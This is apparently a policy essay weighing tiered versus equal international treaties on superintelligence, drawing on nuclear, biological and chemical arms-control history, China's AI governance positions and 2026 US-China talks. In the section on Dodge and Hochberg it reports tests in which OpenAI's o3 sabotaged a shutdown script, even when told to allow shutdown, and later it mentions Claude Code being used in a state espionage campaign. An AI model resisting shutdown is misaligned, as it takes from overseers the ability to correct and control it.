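The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT to stop other countries from getting a weapon that both of them meant to keep. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s a president might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and three months later a committee under Roswell Gilpatric told President Johnson that American influence would decline as more countries got nuclear weapons. The Soviet government worried most about West Germany, which might have gained a share in nuclear weapons through a proposed NATO fleet.

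The United States proposed a draft nuclear non-proliferation treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union proposed its own in September. Neither draft required the country proposing it to give up any nuclear weapons. The main dispute was over a planned NATO nuclear fleet. Washington let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 negotiators had a formula that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone, while allowing the United States to keep its own weapons in Western Europe under American control. On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented separate but identical texts in Geneva.

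Those texts contained no article on disarmament and would have made the treaty indefinite. Article VI and the original 25-year term first appeared in the drafts of January 1968, after non-nuclear states had objected. West Germany and Japan also feared that inspections would handicap their industries, so Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants, but not military sites, to inspectors. The superpowers made real concessions to win signatures, but none limited their arsenals.

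AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* uses this history to argue that rivals can cooperate while they compete, since the two superpowers backed non-proliferation even as they competed for reactor sales and military advantage. But they could agree partly because the treaty restrained neither of them, so they did not have to settle who was ahead. A tiered treaty with the United States and China at the top would be easier to negotiate for the same reason, but it would also leave them free to race each other.

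### What Washington said in 2026

President Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September made US support for either kind of treaty look unlikely. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt" to build an international scheme to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about climate change, which he falsely calls a hoax, and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the Justice Department to watch AI closely. Earlier that day, António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and President Lula of Brazil had called for regulation.

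The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. But when Trump met technology executives at the White House a week later, the terms, as Basu put it, were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

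Taken literally, Trump's objection applies to a tiered treaty as well as an equal ban. American export controls already rank countries without obliging the United States to do anything in return. A tiered treaty would make that ranking more secure, but it would also create commitments that other states could hold the United States to. But Trump was using "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so he did not directly address a ban limited to systems that outperform all humans. His government has also continued a dialogue with China on AI.

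### Should Washington widen its lead before bargaining?

Mahmood reported in a 2 November column that American policymakers want to extend their lead over China by up to two years before negotiating, but the column's account of past treaties repeats McGuire's almost word for word. McGuire left the White House staff before Trump returned to office, and the Council on Foreign Relations takes no position on policy. The two-year lead is therefore an outside expert's proposal, and Trump's speech is better evidence of what the administration wants.

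Writing before a summit in Beijing, McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it honored an agreement, or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten both governments. McGuire instead recommends closing the loopholes in American chip controls to extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. McGuire argues that a Chinese government with no hope of catching up would want limits on American AI, even modest ones, and would be afraid to cheat because the United States might use its superior models to detect it.

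McGuire's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that Washington and Moscow reached nearly all their strategic weapons agreements when they were roughly equal. SALT II, START and New START set the same limits for both sides on delivery vehicles, such as missiles and bombers. The exceptions came when one side thought it had lost the arms race. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire writes that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded that his country could not afford to keep racing.

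The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also notes that the Cold War agreements were reached when the two sides were at rough parity and their relations were improving. This makes it harder to credit the agreements to parity alone. It is also a reason against a campaign of pressure, which would probably make relations worse.

The proposal would delay negotiations by at least 16 months, because even if China made no progress, the American lead would need that long to grow from eight months to 24. McGuire estimates that AI models double in capability every four months. By that measure, American models would become 16 times as capable during those 16 months. If the danger comes from building more capable systems, the United States would take much of the risk before it asked anyone to limit it.

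China might also refuse to give up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. An essay in Lawfare warns that a country falling behind in a race for a decisive weapon has a strong incentive to attack the leader before it wins. By that reasoning, the danger of a Chinese attack could be greatest when Beijing loses hope of catching up.

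### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose negotiating even from a long lead. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

Their main argument is that equal rules would have unequal effects, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. China is also behind in frontier models and hardware, so anything that slowed both countries would help it. They argue that inspectors could not prevent this, because the same model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins, and switching between these tasks leaves no visible trace. They cite Germany's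 violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record with arms control as warnings.

Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled staff to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that control over these supplies could last five to ten years.

Changes in use would matter little to a treaty that limited training, and inspectors could check that limit by counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time can't be inspected or capped either, but their own policy depends on tracking chips. They describe an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise where servers were going, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If governments could close such routes well enough to enforce an embargo, they could also do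 much of what verifying a treaty requires.

A treaty would still need inspectors inside China, where domestic factories make chips that no exporter can track. That output is small for now. McGuire expects it to be about 2% of American firms' AI computing power this year, and Mahmood puts it at about 4%. Inspections would matter more as Chinese output grew.

Their history is also selective. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had binding and intrusive inspections, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. This shows that an adversary can accept such inspections and give up real weapons, although they don't guarantee lasting compliance, since Russia broke the treaty decades later.

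The most important gap in Dodge and Hochberg's argument is that they recommend going as fast as possible without counting the chance that the United States might win the race and then lose control of what it had built. They do cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI is developing something like "a mind of its own", in layman's terms. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote this part of their article.

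### When does racing pay?

How much that omission matters depends on the size of the risk and of the lead, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. A leader wins the race with probability *q*. Winning is worth 100 to it, and losing is worth −100. With probability *p*, the race instead ends in a catastrophe worth −1,000 to it, whoever was winning. A ban that everybody obeys is worth 0.

Without a catastrophe, the race is worth 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) to a leader whose chance of winning is *q*. That is 60 − 40 = 20 if the chance is 60%, and 90 − 10 = 80 if it is 90%.

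With catastrophe included at probability *p*, the race is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 20 − 1,020*p*, to the leader with a 60% chance of winning. This is positive only if *p* is below 20/1,020, or about 2%. For the leader with a 90% chance, the race is worth 80 − 1,080*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 80/1,080, or about 7%. If the real risk were 4%, the leader in a close race should accept the ban, and the leader with a long lead should refuse it.

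A larger lead makes an equal ban harder for the leader to accept. Goldstein and Salib reached a similar conclusion after DeepSeek released R1. They argued that Chinese progress made international collaboration the rational response, although many Americans saw the release as a reason to race harder.

The thresholds move a good deal if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Racing pays a 60% favourite if *p* is below | Racing pays a 90% favourite if *p* is below |
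|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Losing costs 300 | Never pays | 5.7% |
| A catastrophe costs 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| A rival has a 20% chance of breaking the ban and winning unopposed | 4.8% | 11.1% |

The harm from losing might well exceed 100, since the Lawfare essay warns that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. Fear of losing makes a reliable ban more attractive, especially in a close race, but it also makes cheating more frightening. The last row, which covers cheating, assumes that the cheat runs the same risk of catastrophe. If the leader thought cheating was certain to succeed, as Dodge and Hochberg nearly do, it would prefer racing at any level of risk.

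The value of winning is just as uncertain. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If winning were worth only 50 and losing were still worth −100, a leader with a 60% chance of winning would do better to accept the ban, even with no risk of catastrophe.

The trailing state, by contrast, has more reason to sign as the gap widens. Even without a catastrophe, it can expect to lose 20 against a 60% favourite and 80 against a 90% favourite. McGuire is therefore right that a wider American lead could make China more willing to sign. But it would also make the United States less willing to accept equal terms, so the likely result would be a deal that restricted China more than the United States.

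If a ban froze the existing lead, the freeze might be worth 30 to the leader and −30 to the trailing state. In that case, a leader with a 60% chance of winning the race would accept the ban at any level of risk, but its rival would accept only if the risk was above about 1%. If the leader's chance of winning was 90%, the rival would always accept, and the leader would accept only if the risk was above about 4.6%.

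A tiered treaty that stopped the rival would suit the leader best, because the leader would be certain to win. The treaty would be worth 100 − 1,100*p* to the leader, where *p* is the risk. At a risk of 2%, that is 78, while an equal ban and a close race are both worth about 0. The leader would prefer tiers until the risk passed about 9%. The rival would reason the same way about a treaty that stopped the leader, so neither is likely to sign a treaty that exempts only the other. Putting both in the upper tier solves that problem, but then the treaty protects them only against third countries.

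### Why did the great powers give up germs and gas?

Great powers have sometimes accepted equal terms. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. Britain had proposed an international ban that July. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, as they had for the NPT, but this time the ban also applied to them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

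The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet government signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

In negotiations to ban chemical weapons, the United States first asked for a temporary privilege. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98% of the American stockpile within eight years of a treaty, but wanted to keep the rest until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other countries objected that this would create two classes of members. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991 and also promised to give up chemical retaliation once the treaty took effect. By then the United States had little to lose by conceding, because Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical munitions, and the Gulf War had just shown that American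 forces could defeat a chemically armed country without using chemical weapons themselves.

American chemical companies also favoured signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with countries outside it, and the companies warned that staying out could cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997.

People usually explain these bans by the weapons' low military value, fear of the weapons spreading, the ability to verify compliance, or public revulsion. Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because the states that have them have refused an equal ban.

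| Explanation | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes, for states with nuclear weapons | No | Only if its owner could not control it |
| Fear of spread | Strong, and supplies are hard to deny | Strong, but supplies are easier to deny | Strong, and supplies are easier to deny while few firms make the chips |
| Verification | None in the biological treaty; inspections in the chemical one | Possible, but hard for hidden warheads | Promising for large training runs, poor for research |
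| Public revulsion | Strong | Strong in many countries | Growing concern, though people use weaker AI every day |

Low military value best distinguishes the weapons that leading states agreed to ban equally. Public revulsion was strong enough in 1925 for governments to ban the use of gas and germs in war, but great powers kept stockpiles for decades afterwards. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification, so verification cannot explain why states accepted it. Soviet violations of the convention suggest that states will sign an uninspected ban more readily than they will obey it, and they would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban on superintelligence.

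Fear of spread explains why leading states want a treaty, but the NPT shows that it can produce tiers as easily as an equal ban. The chemical weapons negotiations moved towards equal terms partly because ordinary factories in many countries could make the ingredients. The great powers could not simply deny these ingredients to everyone else, so they needed other governments' cooperation, and accepting equal terms was part of how they got it. Advanced chips still come from very few suppliers, which makes a tiered treaty tempting to the leading states. They would have more reason to accept an equal ban if better algorithms or new chipmakers let many more countries train dangerous models.

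Superintelligence would have enormous military value if its owner could control it. If nobody could, it would be worse than useless, and a government would lose nothing usable by giving it up. Biological weapons had a mild form of this defect, because an epidemic might spread back to the side that started it. American and Chinese leaders would therefore accept an equal ban only if they believed that the danger applied to their own laboratories as much as to their rival's. Trump's comparison with climate change suggests that he does not believe this, and for a leader who puts the risk near zero, the calculation above favours racing.

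Others in the United States go further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Another Washington think tank, the Center for American Progress, argues that faster AI development and rogue AI incidents make it worth testing whether China would discuss slowing down, even though neither country trusts the other.

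A serious accident could change leaders' minds faster than any argument. McGuire points out that Washington and Moscow signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and calls it a gamble to wait for a comparable disaster. The negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on how to inspect underground explosions, so they left those out of the treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures now. If inspection methods were ready when an accident frightened the American and Chinese leaders, they would be less likely to settle for a treaty that left out the most dangerous AI work.

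## Which design fits China's insistence on sovereign equality?

A treaty on superintelligence needs China as much as it needs the United States. Unlike the Trump administration, the Chinese government says it wants international rules for AI. It insists that these rules respect sovereign equality, the principle that every state has the same legal standing whatever its size or wealth. Taken literally, the principle would exclude any treaty that ranks states. But China's conduct over nuclear weapons suggests it might interpret the principle more loosely if it had a place in the top tier.

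### What China has asked for

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, sets out China's basic position. It claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country. It opposes forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The last objection is plainly aimed at American export controls, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's announcement.

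Other parts of the Initiative would suit a treaty on dangerous AI. China wants AI to remain under human control and countries to follow "equal rules for all countries". It also wants talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It recommends "tiered" management, but these tiers sort AI systems by risk and do not rank states. A compute threshold that applied in every country would fit this risk-based approach well.

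The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is mostly a development programme. It calls for faster construction of data centres, more open-source software, fewer technology barriers and more help for the Global South. One of its thirteen points covers AI safety, including risk assessments, emergency response and ways to trace misuse. The plan does not limit how capable a model may be or how much computation a developer may use to train it.

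The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in September 2025, sets out China's general position on global governance, with sovereign equality as the "foremost premise". It says that all countries should take part in decisions as equals and that governments should avoid "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements". Yet it also introduces China as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, where China holds a veto. Chinese officials evidently see no contradiction. They could defend a privileged seat in an AI body in the same way, provided the UN or a widely accepted treaty conferred it.

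At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States stressed the freedom to develop frontier AI, the European Union stressed regulation, and China stressed equitable rights to develop AI, according to *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a briefing from the National University of Singapore. The United States and China both want the freedom to build AI, but China wants it for every country, including those to which the United States would deny chips.

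### An organisation for cooperation, not control

China's main institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang suggested in July 2025. Its founders signed the agreement in Shanghai a year later. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that a Council will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out.

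*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a Foreign Ministry briefing, reports that by November China's legislature had ratified the agreement and the number of founding members had risen from 29 to 38. The ministry's spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now work to get the organisation running, so WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. Its planned work is practical cooperation and training, mostly in the Global South, and would not prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

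WAICO would make it harder for China to abandon its stated principles. At the launch, António Guterres said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi told the same conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). If China then signed a treaty that reserved frontier AI for itself and the United States, dozens of WAICO members could cite those speeches against it.

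It is uncertain how much China would pay to keep these partners. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes Beijing's June white paper on global governance as balancing global ambition with financial restraint. In the white paper, the Chinese government urges countries to support the UN system "instead of reinventing the wheel", which is hard to reconcile with founding a separate AI organisation a month later.

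### From critic of the NPT to its defender

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The same day, it said it was breaking the nuclear powers' monopoly, promised never to use the weapons first, and proposed a world summit to ban them completely. The ban would have applied equally to China and the existing nuclear powers.

When the United States and the Soviet Union produced the NPT four years later, Beijing denounced it as a discriminatory scheme to preserve their dominance. The treaty's cut-off date placed China in the upper tier, but the Communist government had no part in writing it. The rival government on Taiwan, which held China's UN seat until 1971, had signed the NPT in China's name.

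China joined the treaty in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, under the same text it had condemned. By then it had a secure arsenal and a growing interest in trade, and its leaders wanted to repair their reputation after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

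China has since helped maintain the division between the tiers. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and since 2016 it has held up India's application to that group because India is not a party to the NPT. India objects to the treaty on much the same grounds as China did in 1968. China also abstained when the UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to negotiate an equal ban on nuclear weapons, and it stayed away from the negotiations. In 2018 it joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in a statement opposing the resulting treaty, the TPNW.

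Chinese diplomats would reply that China still wants complete disarmament and still promises not to use nuclear weapons first. They argue that the states with the largest arsenals must cut theirs first. China has roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have thousands each, and in August 2025 Beijing called it unreasonable to expect China to join disarmament talks with them. If the same argument were applied to AI, American companies would have to stop while Chinese companies caught up.

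This history suggests that China could accept a two-tier AI treaty that placed it in the upper tier. But joining the NPT in 1992 was politically easy, because most states had already accepted the tiers and China only had to take the place reserved for it. In an AI treaty, China would have to help create the lower tier and ask its own partners to enter it.

### Is equality a bargaining tool?

Some American sceptics think China's talk of equality is a tactic. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to use a treaty to slow American companies while Chinese companies cheat. In the part of their article that Claude largely wrote, they call WAICO an opportunity to pose as the architect of AI governance while spreading technology to China and its allies. They point out that in November 2025, less than four months after Li proposed the organisation, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group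 had used its Claude Code tool for espionage. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets, and roughly four intrusions succeeded.

The espionage is a good reason to demand inspections, but it is weak evidence of what China wants from a treaty, since governments routinely spy on countries they negotiate with. China's requests are better evidence, and they only partly fit the sceptics' theory. A government that mainly wanted to slow American companies would propose limits on training, and the Action Plan contains none. In it, China asks for open-source software and fewer barriers to technology, which would help China advance faster without slowing anyone else.

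China's insistence on equality does seem to be a bargaining tool, then, aimed chiefly at export controls. Its support for equal rules could still be valuable, because governments often keep agreements they gain from, and China would gain from equal rules as long as it was behind. But that support might fade if China took the lead, as its objection to nuclear tiers did once it was secure in the upper tier.

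### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's CISS. It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Sceptics on each side thus accused the other side of negotiating from weakness.

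Officials met in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. At the summit, the two countries then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

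The two governments described the same agreement differently, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" throughout. It lists the dialogue seventh of eight items.

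The difference in names could cause trouble in a treaty. In Trump's usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover every chatbot, so negotiators would need another word for systems that outperform all humans. The two sides also left the purpose of the incident channel vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each government would tell the other.

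China and the United States also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, said it must not "drift toward global governance".

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). This extends the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered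 only nuclear weapons. The new rule binds both countries equally, but Bessent described no means of checking it.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far, they have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in command of their armed forces, but not to limit what their companies may train.

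### Could two powers create tiers without a treaty?

The September deal is bilateral and binds only the states that made it, so it does not rank countries. It could become a tiered regime if the two governments began applying their joint decisions to other countries.

The incident channel shows how this might start. To decide which incidents to report, American and Chinese officials would need a shared idea of which models are dangerous. They might then agree that nobody should publish the weights of such a model or sell third countries the chips to train one. Each government could enforce this through its own export rules. A company in Brazil would be unable to buy the chips it needed, although Brazil had signed nothing and had no seat in the talks. The NPT began similarly, with two rivals settling the text before they presented it to everyone else.

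This is unlikely soon. The United States currently uses chip controls against China, so the two are not acting as joint suppliers. Chinese developers have also won foreign users by publishing their models' weights, and the Chinese government promotes open source in its diplomacy. Beijing would have to give up a good deal of influence to help Washington restrict them.

A serious terrorist attack using an open model could change that calculation. An informal arrangement would then appeal to China, because China could keep denouncing discriminatory treaties while taking part in a practice with the same effect. Non-frontier states would be worse off than under a tiered treaty, since they would be promised no benefits and would have no review conference at which to complain.

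### How each design would look from Beijing

China's documents contain something to support most of the designs, and something to oppose all of them.

| Design | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier with China outside | Nothing | Opposition to exclusive groups and technological monopolies |
| International monopoly | Support for a UN institution to govern AI, and for joint laboratories | Every country's equal right to develop AI |
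| Tier with China inside | A special responsibility for major countries | Opposition to discriminatory arrangements |
| Equal ban | Equal rules for all, and human control of AI | The right to develop AI, and freedom from outside interference |

China would almost certainly refuse a tiered treaty that left it outside. The clubs that O'Keefe and Belfield propose, built around America's allies, are very close to what the 2023 Initiative condemns. Belfield's offer of chips in return for safeguards loses value as China builds its own chip industry. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, as China developed its own alternatives. He thinks those alternatives are many years behind. If he is wrong, a club without China could face a rival one, possibly built from WAICO.

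Under an international monopoly, China would have to hand its most advanced work to a body it did not control. Forethought's plan, which gives the United States 52% of the votes, would be unacceptable to China for the reason Gromyko gave in 1947. Equal votes for all 193 UN members would suit Chinese principles better, but WAICO's 38 founders would hold only about a fifth of them. Even voting together, they would fall short of the 65 needed to block a two-thirds decision, and Kazakhstan's membership of an American initiative suggests that they would not vote together. China has asked for an international institution to govern AI, which is a much smaller request than asking for one to build it.

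A two-tier treaty with China in the upper tier would probably serve China's interests best. China would be recognized as America's equal, keep its companies working and face fewer new competitors. But the arrangement would hurt its standing with the Global South, so Beijing would want the privilege to look like a responsibility. Drafters could help by giving China a privileged seat, like the one it would have on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, without including any article that names two classes of states. China has been comfortable with a similar arrangement at the Security Council.

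An equal ban fits China's principles most closely, as long as it covers only superintelligence. If AI must always remain under human control, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, then by China's own standard nobody should build one. Some leading Chinese scientists have accepted this conclusion. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, both work at Tsinghua University and signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In March 2024 they had already joined Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for all AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

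These scientists do not speak for the government, and other Chinese scholars have asked for less. After the May summit, a Fudan University analysis (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States promising, but supporting a dialogue does not commit anyone to a ban.

Beijing would find a ban much easier to accept than the limits needed to enforce it. The MIRI draft's training ceiling would freeze the American lead and bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. However, China has accepted inspections on equal terms before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and opened its chemical plants to the OPCW.

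The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is the closest precedent for a ban that freezes one country's lead. China signed it after 45 tests, although the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and would keep what it had learned from them. But China had completed its last series of tests eight weeks before signing, and neither country has ratified the treaty. Chinese leaders may likewise want to finish catching up in AI before they agree to a ban.

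American negotiators might shorten that wait by offering chips. If inspectors could see every large cluster and stop any run above the ceiling, Washington would have less reason to withhold chips intended for permitted uses. China would get relief from the export controls it has complained about since 2023, in return for giving up a technology that neither government knows how to control.

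## Would the privileged states race each other inside a tiered treaty?

A tiered treaty that put both the United States and China in the upper tier would leave them free to race each other. Non-frontier states would promise not to train frontier models, but the two countries closest to superintelligence would keep training them, each worried mainly about the other.

Barring lower-tier states from building superintelligence might slow the leaders slightly if they feared being overtaken by a third country. But American officials who argue for speed nearly always cite China, which would be in the upper tier. The treaty could also help the leaders go faster, since chips and researchers that might have gone to a project in France or the Emirates could go to California or Hangzhou instead.

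### What the superpowers built after 1968

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads, roughly three quarters of them American. By the mid-1980s it had more than 70,000 (L'Orient Today, *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). Nearly all the growth was Soviet. According to the data site Voronoi, the American stockpile was above 31,000 in the late 1960s, and the Soviet one peaked at over 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The American total fell as the armed forces scrapped old short-range weapons, but the number of American warheads on long-range missiles and bombers more than doubled during the 1970s.

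In the same period the NPT did fairly well at closing the lower tier, but the world's arsenals still grew by about 80%.

The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 86% of them American or Russian, according to *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), a table from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. About 9,745 were in usable military stockpiles, 131 more than a year earlier. According to SIPRI, the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and new warheads may soon outnumber the dismantled ones.

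The two powers limited their competition through separate agreements with each other:

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen near existing numbers | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile | Its five-year term ran out |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers each, later 2,250 | The total number of warheads | The US Senate never approved it |
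| Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987) | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under agreed counting rules | Short-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Warheads in storage, and short-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

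The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, their first treaty to cap the total number of long-range nuclear warheads, 23 years after the NPT. Until then, they had competed in whatever earlier limits left open. After SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile. A cap on training compute could similarly lead companies to put more work into better algorithms and further training of existing models.

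New START worked while both sides followed it. In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, both below the treaty's limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives two main reasons why nothing replaced the treaty: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. China's arsenal is still far smaller than the American or Russian one, but its growth was enough to help prevent a new treaty between those two countries.

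The nuclear race was survivable partly because the extra warheads did no harm unless somebody used them. A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe as soon as somebody built it, so the speed of the race matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In an AI race, they write, officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

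### How a rival makes the leader less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first.
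- The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to that rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still finishing first. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower has no reason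 to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, its safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning would then be worth slightly less to it than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it can expect from letting the leader win. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it could expect from letting the leader win.

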